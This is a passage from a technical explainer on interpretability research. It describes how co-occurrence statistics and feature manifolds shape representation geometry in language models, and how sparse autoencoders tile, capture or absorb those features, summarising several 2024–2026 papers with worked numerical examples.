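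This explains how Elhage and colleagues could also find merged pairs. The two features in each pair always fired together but with independent strengths, so the correlation between their values was only about 0.75 when they fired rarely. Merging them lost a quarter of one feature's variance and made the two impossible to tell apart. The month circle avoids this problem because two dimensions are enough to give twelve features different directions.

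### From artificial months to 10,000 words

Prieto and colleagues tested how the number of dimensions affects the arrangement of feature directions, using twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, like the months. A linear autoencoder arranged the directions in a circle that followed the cycle, as the theory predicts. An autoencoder with a ReLU did the same when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it stored the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the circle disappeared. With twelve, the feature directions were all perpendicular to each other.

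They then took passages of real text, each 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles), and recorded which of 10,000 frequent words each passage contained. An autoencoder with a ReLU learned to compress and reconstruct these lists. The ground-truth features are the words, so the results don't depend on whether an SAE found the right features.

With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed the circle described earlier, and PCA on the raw word lists gave the same circle. The researchers also trained a decoder without a ReLU on the compressed vectors. It recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, even though no two months had perpendicular directions, so the ReLU was hardly needed to separate them.

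The feature directions for seasonal words pointed towards those of the months they occur with. "December" therefore helped the network restore "Christmas". A passage that named every month had little effect on "Christmas" because the months' contributions nearly cancelled.

Words connected with the Beatles relied on interference even more. The reconstruction of "Beatles" on its own was close to zero, but its $R^2$ across real passages was above 0.5. In 81% of the validation passages that contained the word, its reconstruction was better than when it appeared alone. That percentage is weaker evidence than the $R^2$, because almost any positive contribution improves on zero, while the $R^2$ also counts passages in which related words appear without "Beatles". In those passages, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most of the false readings, so the model used both ways of handling interference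 for this word.

Prieto and colleagues also counted the words a decoder could recover with an $R^2$ of at least 0.5, this time in a network with 800 dimensions. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, which they describe as in linear superposition. Another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably fell short of the threshold.

Some of the 522 words may not be cases of helpful interference. A linear decoder can also recover a word whose direction barely overlaps with any other word's, and the most frequent words are the most likely to have such directions. The definition of linear superposition requires each word to overlap with at least one other, but even a tiny overlap satisfies it.

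### Room, weight decay and frequency

The number of dimensions affected real words and the artificial months similarly. With 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Large language models are usually trained with weight decay too, which makes the result more relevant to them.

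As the researchers added dimensions, some groups of words lost their structure before others. The directions for the months became nearly perpendicular while those for the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered arrangement. A single model may therefore align one group of correlated features and separate another. If SAE features behave the same way, decoder vectors should match firing patterns less closely among frequent features than among rarer ones with similar correlations.

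Clusters also appeared among words that the network recovered badly, with an $R^2$ below 0.3. In the 200-dimensional network, medical, astronomical and chemical terms occupied separate regions, even though the network stored many of them only partially. Similar directions can therefore mean that a network has kept what several words share and lost what distinguishes them.

The experiments have several limits as a guide to language models:

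- The autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, whereas a language model has to compute something new from it. In a step towards realism, Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer to report which words had appeared so far, and it also produced clusters and a month circle. But that task still consists of remembering which words occur together.
- The weights that store a word are also the weights that read it. In a language model, later layers can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stored it, and so avoid some interference without moving the stored directions.
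- Two words count as occurring together if they appear in the same 20-line passage. Longer passages strengthened the shared structure and made more of the reconstruction linear. The results therefore bear more on the agreement that Li and colleagues found over 256-token blocks than on features that fire on the same token.

Prieto and colleagues also don't have a complete theory of when a network will use correlations and when it will filter. They note that correlations can't explain every circle, since a network may also form one to represent an angle used in a calculation.

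### Deriving shapes from word statistics

For simple word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, the link between vectors and co-occurrence is close to a theorem. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use the matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

where $P_i$ is how often word $i$ occurs and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. The entry is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for words that meet twice as often. Embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products reproduce this matrix as well as the number of dimensions allows. In these models, co-occurrence does determine the angles between vectors, which a firing record alone doesn't do for an SAE.

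The circle follows from a symmetry in the text. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the number of months between them, so each row of the month matrix is the previous row shifted by one place. The principal components of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. The slowest sine and cosine each complete one cycle per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with a time constant of half a year, the twice-yearly wave is about half as large as the yearly one.

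The same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve for historical years, because they don't repeat in a cycle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, in larger text-embedding models and in the hidden states of language models.

In their most useful experiment for comparing vectors with firing patterns, they deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the matrix for 25,000 words and computed embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. The months, leaving out "May", still formed a circle in the right order because the information also came from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

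A small calculation shows why the deletion matters so little. Suppose 100 words belong to the same season and every entry in their matrix is 1. Now set the entry for one pair to 0, as if those two words appeared together only as often as expected by chance. The best one-dimensional embedding still gives that pair a dot product of 0.98, because both words still have entries of 1 with the other 98 words, and one dimension cannot fit both those entries and the 0.

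Two features can have similar vectors because they fire alongside the same other features, even if they never fire together. This is a reason to compare whole rows of the co-activation matrix, as well as phi, before concluding that vectors and firing patterns disagree. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses "structural interference" for overlap that reflects real relationships in the data, such as the order of the weekdays, and "incidental interference" for overlap between unrelated features.

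Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word embeddings. Their theory doesn't cover how a language model changes a word's vector according to its context. For example, when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer. The theory covers concepts that vary continuously, such as time and place, but not hierarchies such as animal, dog and beagle.

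### Starting from meaning instead of counts

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) derives curved shapes without using co-occurrence. The paper defines a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as years on a timeline or hues on a colour wheel. It assumes that each value has its own unit vector and that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between their vectors is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $s^2$ between the values.

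By the earlier formula for distances between unit vectors, nearby values then satisfy

$$\|v - v'\|^2 = 2 - 2g(s^2) \approx -2g'(0)\, s^2$$

Each small step along the concept therefore corresponds to a proportional step along the curve of vectors, so the two path lengths are also proportional. The straight-line distance between the vectors for distant values can be misleading, because the curve may bend. Bending can be useful to a model, since a curve that extends into more dimensions lets later layers compute more functions of the concept with a single linear operation.

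Modell and colleagues measured the position of each twentieth-century year along the curve that the years form in GPT-2 small. The rank correlation between these positions and the true order was above 0.99, which is strong evidence that the model arranges years in sequence. The result doesn't show why, because the theory assumes the relationship between cosine and distance without explaining how training produces it.

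Word statistics are one candidate explanation, but this theory doesn't quite agree with that of Modell and colleagues. If cosine similarity decays exponentially with distance, as the co-occurrences of months and years roughly do, then halving a small distance in meaning shrinks the distance between vectors to about 0.71 of its original size, rather than the 0.5 that Modell and colleagues' assumption implies. An embedding with few dimensions lacks the highest-frequency components, so its ratio would be closer to 0.5 for very close values. Comparing the vectors of years one, two and four apart would help to show which rule a given model follows.

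The theories also differ on what should count as a match. If vectors follow meaning alone, two similar hues should have similar vectors however often they occur together, so a mismatch with firing patterns would be unsurprising. If vectors follow word statistics, a mismatch that remains after comparing whole rows would need another explanation.

### The same pressures inside a sparse autoencoder

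All these theories concern the directions a model uses, but researchers measure the decoder vectors of an SAE, whose training exerts pressures of its own. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, study these through what they call effective interference:

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j) \times \pi_{ij} \times M_{ij}$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both features fire, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. Effective interference is the cross term from the earlier formula for the length of the reconstruction, written as separate factors. For example, if $M_{ij}$ is 4 for two pairs of features, a pair with a cosine of 0.1 that fires together on 10% of tokens has an effective interference of 0.04, while a pair with a cosine of 0.8 that fires together on 0.1% of tokens has an effective interference of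 0.0032.

Suppose an SAE has no encoder bias and each encoder vector equals the matching decoder vector. If two features fire with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$ and their vectors have a cosine of $\rho$, the encoder computes the first activation as $z_1 + \rho z_2$. This is correct only if $\rho = 0$, so training pushes the vectors of features that fire together towards being perpendicular. Training puts no such direct pressure on features that never fire together.

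Most SAEs are less constrained. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3 and, when both features fire, the first averages 3 and the second averages 2. The encoder's estimate of the first then averages 3.6. A bias of −0.6 corrects the average, as does multiplying the encoder vector by 0.83. A separate encoder vector can do better if it is perpendicular to the other feature's decoder vector, as in the two-feature example at the beginning. The second feature then doesn't affect the estimate of the first, even if their decoder vectors are similar.

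Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on the language model Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features and about 40 active per token. In the constrained versions, pairs that fired together often and strongly had cosines near zero or negative. With a bias, adjustable encoder lengths or separate encoder vectors, more of these pairs had positive cosines. With separate encoder vectors, the cross terms' net contribution was about 15–25% of the reconstruction's mean squared length.

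Costa and Tolooshams use "constructive" differently from Prieto and colleagues. They call positive cross terms constructive, but a positive cross term makes the reconstruction longer, which may bring it closer to the hidden state or take it further away. The experiments have no ground truth for which directions Pythia-160M uses, so they can't show whether the constrained or the free SAEs reflect those directions better.

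They do show that an SAE's design can change how similar the vectors of co-active features are, even when the model stays the same. The standard design described earlier has both a bias and separate encoder vectors, so it can preserve alignment between features that fire together. If a researcher finds perpendicular, co-active features in an SAE without separate encoder vectors, retraining it with them would test whether the constraint made the features perpendicular.

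## How a curved concept is divided among many features

Many features with similar decoder vectors rarely fire together because they cover different parts of the same concept. Suppose the hidden states for a concept lie on a circle, and an SAE has 24 features pointing at evenly spaced positions around it. Each hidden state activates the two nearest features. Features two places apart then have a cosine of 0.87 but never fire on the same token. Of the 72 pairs with a cosine above 0.7, 48 never fire together.

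A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the hidden states for one concept lie. The circle of weekdays is an example, and temperature and colour seem to have manifolds too. An SAE tiles a manifold when it covers the shape with many features that each fire on one part. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens and how to find the features that tile the same manifold. Goodfire's grouping method, described earlier, is based on this paper.

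### Hidden states as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues assume that a hidden state is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present on the token, and $m_i$ is a point on the manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$ for concept $i$. In a sentence about a cold Tuesday, one term might be a point near the cold end of the temperature manifold, and another might be the Tuesday point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, this "additive mixture of manifolds" reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers use the mixture as a working model and don't claim that language models satisfy it exactly.

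A manifold's own dimension can differ from the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle is one-dimensional because one number, the angle, fixes a position on it, but it lies in a two-dimensional plane. The dimension of the flat space, written $k$ below, determines how many decoder vectors an SAE needs to span the manifold.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE captures a manifold, in the sense that Bhalla and colleagues define, if a single group $S^*$ of at most $k$ features reconstructs every point on it to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

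$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in S^*} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}$$

The features in the group then work like coordinate axes. The same features describe every point on the manifold, and only their activations change from point to point.

Tiling has two forms. In shattering, the features divide the manifold into patches with little overlap, so moving along the manifold turns one feature off and the next one on, as with place cells. In dilution, several features fire at each point and the active set changes gradually, but no group of $k$ features covers the whole manifold.

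| | Features used | Decoder vectors | Firing | Couplings between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capture** | About $k$ | Can be perpendicular | The whole group fires together | Positive |
| **Shattering** | Many more than $k$ | Similar for neighbours if the patches are small | One or a few features at a time | Negative |
| **Dilution** | Many more than $k$ | Similar for neighbours if the patches are small | Overlapping subgroups | Mixed |

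The couplings in the last column measure whether one feature's firing makes another more or less likely to fire, after accounting for the other features. A later part of this section explains how to fit them.

The same circle can therefore produce either kind of mismatch: features with similar vectors that fire on different inputs (shattering), or features with dissimilar vectors that fire together (capture). In dilution the two structures partly agree, because features whose firing overlaps also tend to be close on the manifold.

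Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under three conditions. The dictionary must contain $k$ features whose vectors span exactly the flat space containing the manifold. The reconstruction error must be small. The cosine between any two decoder vectors in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. This limit is one third for a circle and one fifth for a sphere.

The similarity condition excludes any dictionary that already tiles the circle finely. Nine evenly spaced features have a cosine of 0.77 between neighbours. The theorem also concerns an idealised procedure for choosing activations, not an SAE's learned encoder, and it allows negative activations, which standard SAEs do not. With only positive activations, two perpendicular features can reach a quarter of a circle centred on zero, and no two features can reach more than half. The theorem therefore shows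 that some dictionaries are good enough for capture, but it gives little reason to expect training to produce one.

### Why training favours tiling

Engels and colleagues argued that the sparsity penalty favours tiling. The size of the advantage is easy to calculate for a circle of radius 1. If an SAE reconstructs every point exactly from the two nearest of its evenly spaced features, the activations on a token add up to an average of 1.27 with four features, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24.

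*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a more general version. Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular features that span the circle, and a point lies halfway between them. In the paper's version of the loss, the penalty $\lambda$ makes the SAE reduce each activation by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of length $1.41\lambda$ along the diagonal. A new feature lowers the loss if its decoder vector has a dot product above $\lambda$ with this error, as a feature pointing along the diagonal does. In $d$ dimensions the error can reach $\lambda\sqrt{d}$, so the true axes are never the best solution once the dictionary has a spare feature.

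The number of features needed grows quickly with dimension. If each point must be within $\varepsilon$ of the line through a single decoder vector, covering a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions takes at least a constant times $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ features. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the radius, this gives 10 features in two dimensions, 100 in three and 1,000 in four, ignoring the constant.

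The proof shows that a better solution exists, but not that training finds it. Dalili and Mahdavi construct a path from the true axes to a lower loss by rotating a spare decoder vector. The loss is flat along the first part of this path, so no gradient initially pushes the vector along it. Their argument also depends on a penalty on the size of activations, which SAEs with a fixed number of active features don't have. For those SAEs, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) give a different reason in *Structuring Sparsity*. Representing a circle faithfully uses two of the allowed active features, while approximating one region with a nearby vector uses only one.

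### Rare concepts that tiling can crowd out

A feature that refines a common manifold isn't available for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing $N$ features among the concepts in the data. If concept $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ features, the total loss is

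$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on concept $i$ when it is present. A concept that is simply present or absent needs one feature, and more bring no benefit. A manifold's loss can keep falling as it receives more.

The tiling figures above show how this can crowd out other concepts. Going from eight features to 24 on the circle lowers the average total activation by about 0.003 per added feature. If the penalty weight is 0.1 and the circle's concept is present on 10% of tokens, each added feature lowers the total loss by about 0.00003. Learning a new present-or-absent concept lowers the loss by 0.9 on the tokens where it occurs. Adding a feature to the circle therefore lowers the SAE's total loss more than learning any concept rarer than about one token in 30,000.

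Michaud and colleagues derive a threshold for when this becomes severe. They assume that the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on every manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts discovered grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, making the dictionary ten times as large yields only 6.8 times as many concepts.

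A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's features. In a simulation where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others needed one feature each, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts when $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, because nearly all its other features were used to represent the manifold.

It's unclear whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts or the shapes of most manifolds. The model also assumes that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each feature serves only one concept. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a perfect circle, the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of features. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile the shape and the loss levelled off early. The researchers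 consider this arguably their most important observation. If concepts in real hidden states vary in strength as well as value, tiling may leave few rare concepts without features.

### Tests on known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues tested their account on artificial data with 48 known manifolds. The manifolds were six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and flat disks, placed at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points from four manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 features and allowed each SAE between 3 and 25 active features per data point.

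Capture was measured as the share of one manifold's contribution that the SAE still reconstructed using only the few decoder vectors that explained the most variance in that contribution. Capture was best with about four active features. With fewer, the manifolds were shattered, and with many more, redundant features fired at each point.

The best value is lower than one might expect, since the flat spaces for the eight shapes have 2.6 dimensions on average and spanning four of them takes about ten coordinates. An SAE with four active features can use only one per manifold on average, which is hard to reconcile with a group of features that fires together. The couplings between features matched the true manifolds most clearly with 8 to 16 active features. The two measures therefore favour different numbers of active features, so choosing an SAE's sparsity from the first alone would be risky.

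The benchmark is also easier than a real model. The flat spaces of all 48 manifolds have at most 126 dimensions in total, slightly fewer than the 128 available. By the paper's definition, this isn't superposition, although the spaces overlap somewhat because they are placed randomly.

### Tiling in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues studied a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, using its hidden states from layer 19 and nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years. They trained SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, on 500 million tokens.

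None of the SAE designs achieved compact capture on average. The variance explained rose as the researchers allowed more features per concept, but it levelled off only when the number of features was well above the manifold's dimension. Individual features covered local patches of the manifold. In Goodfire's temperature example, a feature for cold weather fires at one end of the manifold and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. Because the patches overlapped, Bhalla and colleagues place these SAEs in the dilution regime.

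The features for years show that the co-activation structure can have a different shape from the manifold. Most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit of the year, which fired on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. If this division were complete, 1923 would activate a feature for the 1920s and a feature for years ending in 3. Each last-digit feature would fire with every decade feature but never with another last-digit feature. The co-activation graph would then look like a grid of digits and decades, where 1923 and 1924 would be linked only by their shared decade, while the hidden states lie along a curve in order of date.

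The division also depends on the SAE. Decoder vectors from different SAEs matched only weakly. Feature activations matched slightly better on random text, and they matched well on hidden states from a single manifold. A particular mismatched pair may therefore disappear in another SAE trained on the same model, even if both SAEs preserve the shape of the concept.

### Steering along a manifold

Steering means changing a hidden state while the model runs, to see how the model's output changes. Bhalla and colleagues used it to test whether the manifolds affect Llama's output. For temperature, they gave the model sentences such as "Today it's 50 degrees Fahrenheit outside", sorted the hidden states into bins by temperature and averaged the hidden states in each bin. They then moved a hidden state in short steps from one average to the next and tracked the probabilities of words such as "freezing",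 "chilly", "warm" and "burning".

The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order, as they did for the other continuous concepts tested, including the weekdays. This is good evidence that the model uses these positions in the hidden states.

A smooth change in output probabilities is weaker evidence that the concepts are continuous. A language model's output probabilities change continuously with its hidden state, so a sufficiently gradual move between two separate clusters would also change them smoothly. In the same model, Gupta and colleagues found gaps between the weekdays that did not represent times of day.

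The experiment also moved hidden states directly instead of changing SAE features. With tiling, changing one feature would probably work less well, because adding a fixed vector usually takes a hidden state off a curved manifold. If the seven days lay evenly on a circle, adding Wednesday's vector to a Monday state would produce a state that points towards Tuesday but is 25% too long. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with individual features is often unreliable.

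### From firing patterns to groups of features

An SAE doesn't indicate which features tile the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues look for these groups of features in the firing patterns, using the Ising model from physics. Their method has five steps.

1. Record only whether each feature fires on each token, with $s_i = 1$ if it does and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't.
2. Fit a probability distribution over these patterns:

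$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

3. Divide the features into groups with strong couplings inside each group, ignoring the signs of the couplings.
4. Keep a group if its activations vary mainly in a few directions, as they should for a low-dimensional manifold.
5. Plot the hidden states in the space spanned by the group's decoder vectors and look for a shape.

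In the second step, $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ for the direct link between features $i$ and $j$. In practice, the method predicts each feature's firing from all the others. The log-odds that feature $i$ fires are $2(h_i + \sum_j J_{ij} s_j)$, so a positive coupling means feature $i$ is more likely to fire when feature $j$ does, if the other features stay the same. A penalty sets weak couplings to zero.

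The method can find both captured and shattered manifolds because its third step ignores signs. The signs help tell the two apart afterwards. A group's features fire together if nearly all the couplings within it are positive, and exclude each other if nearly all are negative.

### Why a coupling differs from an overlap

Two features can have a large raw overlap but zero coupling. Suppose a feature for computer code fires on 10,000 of 100,000 tokens. Features for indentation and for variable names each fire on half of those tokens and on 1% of the rest, independently of each other in both cases. The indentation and variable-name features then fire together 2,509 times, against 348 expected by chance, and their phi coefficient is 0.39. Their coupling is still zero, because the code feature fully explains the link.

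The reverse can happen with features that exclude each other. Suppose that in a million tokens a general weekday feature fires on 700, and that Monday and Tuesday features each fire on 100 of those 700 but never on the same token. As with the weekdays earlier, phi over the whole corpus is almost the same for this pair as for two unrelated rare features. Among the 700 weekday tokens, however, independent Monday and Tuesday features would fire together about 14 times. The fact that they never do is strong evidence of exclusion, and the fitted coupling is negative.

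| Pair | Joint firings | Jaccard | Phi | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation and variable names | 2,509 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Monday and Tuesday | 0 | 0 | About 0 | Negative |
| Two unrelated rare features | 0 | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

Couplings account only for the effects of features that are in the model. If the SAE had no feature for code, the coupling between indentation and variable names would be 0.75 instead of zero. Features can therefore be grouped together because they share a topic that has no feature in the dictionary. The guarantee that a zero coupling means no direct link also assumes that every combination of active features is possible, which is false for SAEs that always activate the same number of features.

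### Cosine and co-activation as ways to find manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on features from Llama. For colours, weekdays and temperature, they took the three features that best represented each concept and checked which measures grouped the nine features by concept. Ising couplings and the conditional probability of firing together did this most clearly. Cosines between decoder vectors and correlations between activation strengths both failed. The researchers conclude that belonging to a manifold depends on which features fire together rather than on where their vectors point.

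This result is compatible with the trial by Engels and colleagues, even though their clusters based on Jaccard similarity were less interesting than those based on cosine similarity. A strong negative Ising coupling counts as a link, so Ising couplings can link features that exclude each other, which Jaccard similarity can't do.

Whether clustering by cosine can find a ring also depends on how many features the ring contains. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, the clusters that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 contained nine features for days and 16 for months. If these features were evenly spaced around a circle, each would have a cosine of 0.77 (days) or 0.92 (months) with its nearest neighbours, which is enough for clustering to connect the whole ring. Three evenly spaced features would all have cosines of −0.5 with each other. The comparison in Llama used only three features per concept,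 so cosine might have failed there even if the full set formed a perfect ring.

The choice of features may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhalla and colleagues select features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. If they selected the nine features this way, they would have tended to skip any feature whose vector resembled one already chosen.

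It is also unclear whether the Ising model is necessary, because the conditional probability of firing together, a much simpler measure, also separated the nine features. This measure works when features overlap, as they do in dilution, but should fail for pure shattering. A fairer test would apply cosine, conditional probability and Ising couplings to one complete dictionary and count how many known manifolds each recovers.

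Bhalla and colleagues ran the Ising method without labels on a full SAE with 32,768 features, which has about 537 million possible couplings. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold they hadn't looked for, which seems to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement is. These examples are encouraging, but Bhalla and colleagues don't report how many groups had no clear meaning. They call the approach a workaround because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

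### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Another approach is to change the dictionary so it doesn't have to tile the curve. In a subspace dictionary, each entry is a block of several decoder vectors that switch on or off together. The sparsity rule counts active blocks, so using all the directions within a block adds no more to the count than using one. A block of two vectors can represent an entire circle.

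Dalili and Mahdavi's version, SASA, activates the blocks with the largest outputs and penalizes unnecessary dimensions in each block. They prove that, for a single concept in isolation, the best solution under a suitable penalty is to put the whole concept in one block. This reverses their result for ordinary SAEs.

In GPT-2, one SASA block of six vectors responded to days, months, seasons and years, whereas the clusters that Engels and colleagues found for days, months and years contained 35 ordinary features. The block separated the four kinds of time from each other and preserved the order of the seasons. However, it takes 14 dimensions to account for 90% of the variance in the hidden states for these concepts, so six vectors can't represent all of it. The block also combines several concepts that a researcher might prefer to keep separate.

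SASA reduced a related problem called feature absorption, where a specific feature fires in place of a general one that should also fire. When Dalili and Mahdavi trained several designs on the same GPT-2 data, the average absorption score was 0.046 for SASA and 0.114 for the best ordinary SAE. However, SASA's reconstruction was slightly worse than that SAE's, explaining 98.9% of the variance instead of 99.3%.

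Fel and colleagues developed three similar designs, which they call block-sparse featurizers, and tested them mainly on vision models. On artificial sums of known manifolds, a single block reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of its manifold, while a single feature of an ordinary SAE reconstructed about 53%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because one direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle, however good the SAE is.

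Results from real vision models are more informative. In the image model DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available. In the image classifier InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found many neurons and SAE features that each responded to curves in a narrow range of angles. A single block responded to curves at every angle and represented the whole circle of orientations. When Fel and colleagues changed the outputs of individual blocks in an image generator, the images varied smoothly within one concept, such as kinds of pretzel.

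They argue that blocks also describe hidden states more compactly. For example, specifying which 48 of 24,576 separate features are active takes about 497 bits, while specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks of three are active takes about 164. But this count treats every combination of separate features as equally likely. If the features that tile a manifold fire in predictable patterns, a code that used those patterns would need fewer bits, and the advantage of blocks would shrink.

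When a concept fits in one block, it is no longer split into tiles that have similar vectors but fire separately. However, the vectors within a block always switch on together, and in one of the designs by Fel and colleagues they are exactly perpendicular. Comparing individual vectors in that design therefore shows the opposite mismatch, perpendicular vectors that fire together. This mismatch is not meaningful in itself, because rotating the vectors within their subspace, and the activations with them, leaves the block's output unchanged.

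The comparison therefore has to be between blocks instead of vectors, checking the angles between the blocks' subspaces against how often the blocks fire together. Neither team reports this comparison. It could still show mismatches, since two blocks for "topology" in different kinds of text would have similar subspaces but fire separately. Blocks may also suit language less well than images. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying them directly to language would impose the wrong structure, much as ordinary SAEs do with manifolds.

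## Mismatches produced by the sparse autoencoder itself

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same hidden states perfectly and still show opposite mismatches. Suppose a general concept, such as "starts with S", is present on 20% of tokens, and a specific one, such as the word "short", is present on half of those. (Real shares would be far lower, but these simplify the arithmetic.) The model represents the two concepts as perpendicular unit vectors $g$ and $s$. The hidden state is then $g$ on 10% of tokens, $g + s$ on another 10%, and zero on the rest.

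For a general concept and a more specific one, a faithful dictionary has one feature for each, while an absorbing dictionary has one feature for the general concept on its own and one for the two together.

| | Faithful | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | $g$ and $s$ | $g$ and $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| First feature fires on | 20% of tokens | 10% |
| Second feature fires on | 10% | 10% |
| Both fire on | 10% | 0% |
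| Cosine | 0 | 0.71 |
| Phi | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| Active features per token | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total activation per token | 0.30 | 0.24 |

For the same model, the faithful features have dissimilar vectors but fire together, while the absorbing features have similar vectors but fire on different inputs. The absorbing dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty because it gives the same reconstructions with less activation.

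### Absorption in trained SAEs

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) named this effect and produced it in a small experiment. They built inputs from four perpendicular ground-truth features and trained an SAE with four entries. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature fired only alongside a more common one, the SAE added the common feature's direction to the rarer feature's decoder vector, and its entry for the common feature did not fire when both were present.

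They also prove that the penalty rewards every step towards absorption. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and set the decoder vectors $d$ and encoder vectors $e$ to

$$d_1 = g, \quad d_2 = s + \delta g, \quad e_1 = g - \delta s, \quad e_2 = s$$

When both concepts are present, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)g + s + \delta g = g + s$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The total activation falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The proof lets $d_2$ grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, as in the standard design, the total is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily, from 2 to about 1.41.

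At $\delta = 0.5$, halfway to complete absorption, the cosine is 0.45 but phi is still 0.67, because both features fire whenever both concepts are present. Partial absorption can therefore make the pair look like a match. Phi drops to −0.11 only when absorption is complete.

The experiments produced partial absorption when the general ground-truth feature varied in strength. When both ground-truth features had strength 1, the specific entry fired at 1.27 and the general entry at only 0.22. A researcher who ignored activations below 0.5 would conclude that the two entries never fire together.

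The clearest case from a language model is in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b. One feature fires on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S. That is about a fifth of the S feature's cosine, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Of the features switched off one at a time, the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the S direction was removed from its decoder vector, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

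This is strong evidence that absorption happens in practice, but judging by the numbers, the cosine is probably lower than in the example above. If the specific part of a decoder vector is five times as long as the absorbed part, the vector's cosine with the general feature is 0.20 instead of 0.71. The two features then don't fire together and their vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a researcher could easily think they are unrelated.

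Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their test probably undercounts absorption, because it doesn't count cases where the general feature still fires weakly or where several features share the absorbed direction.

### Splitting

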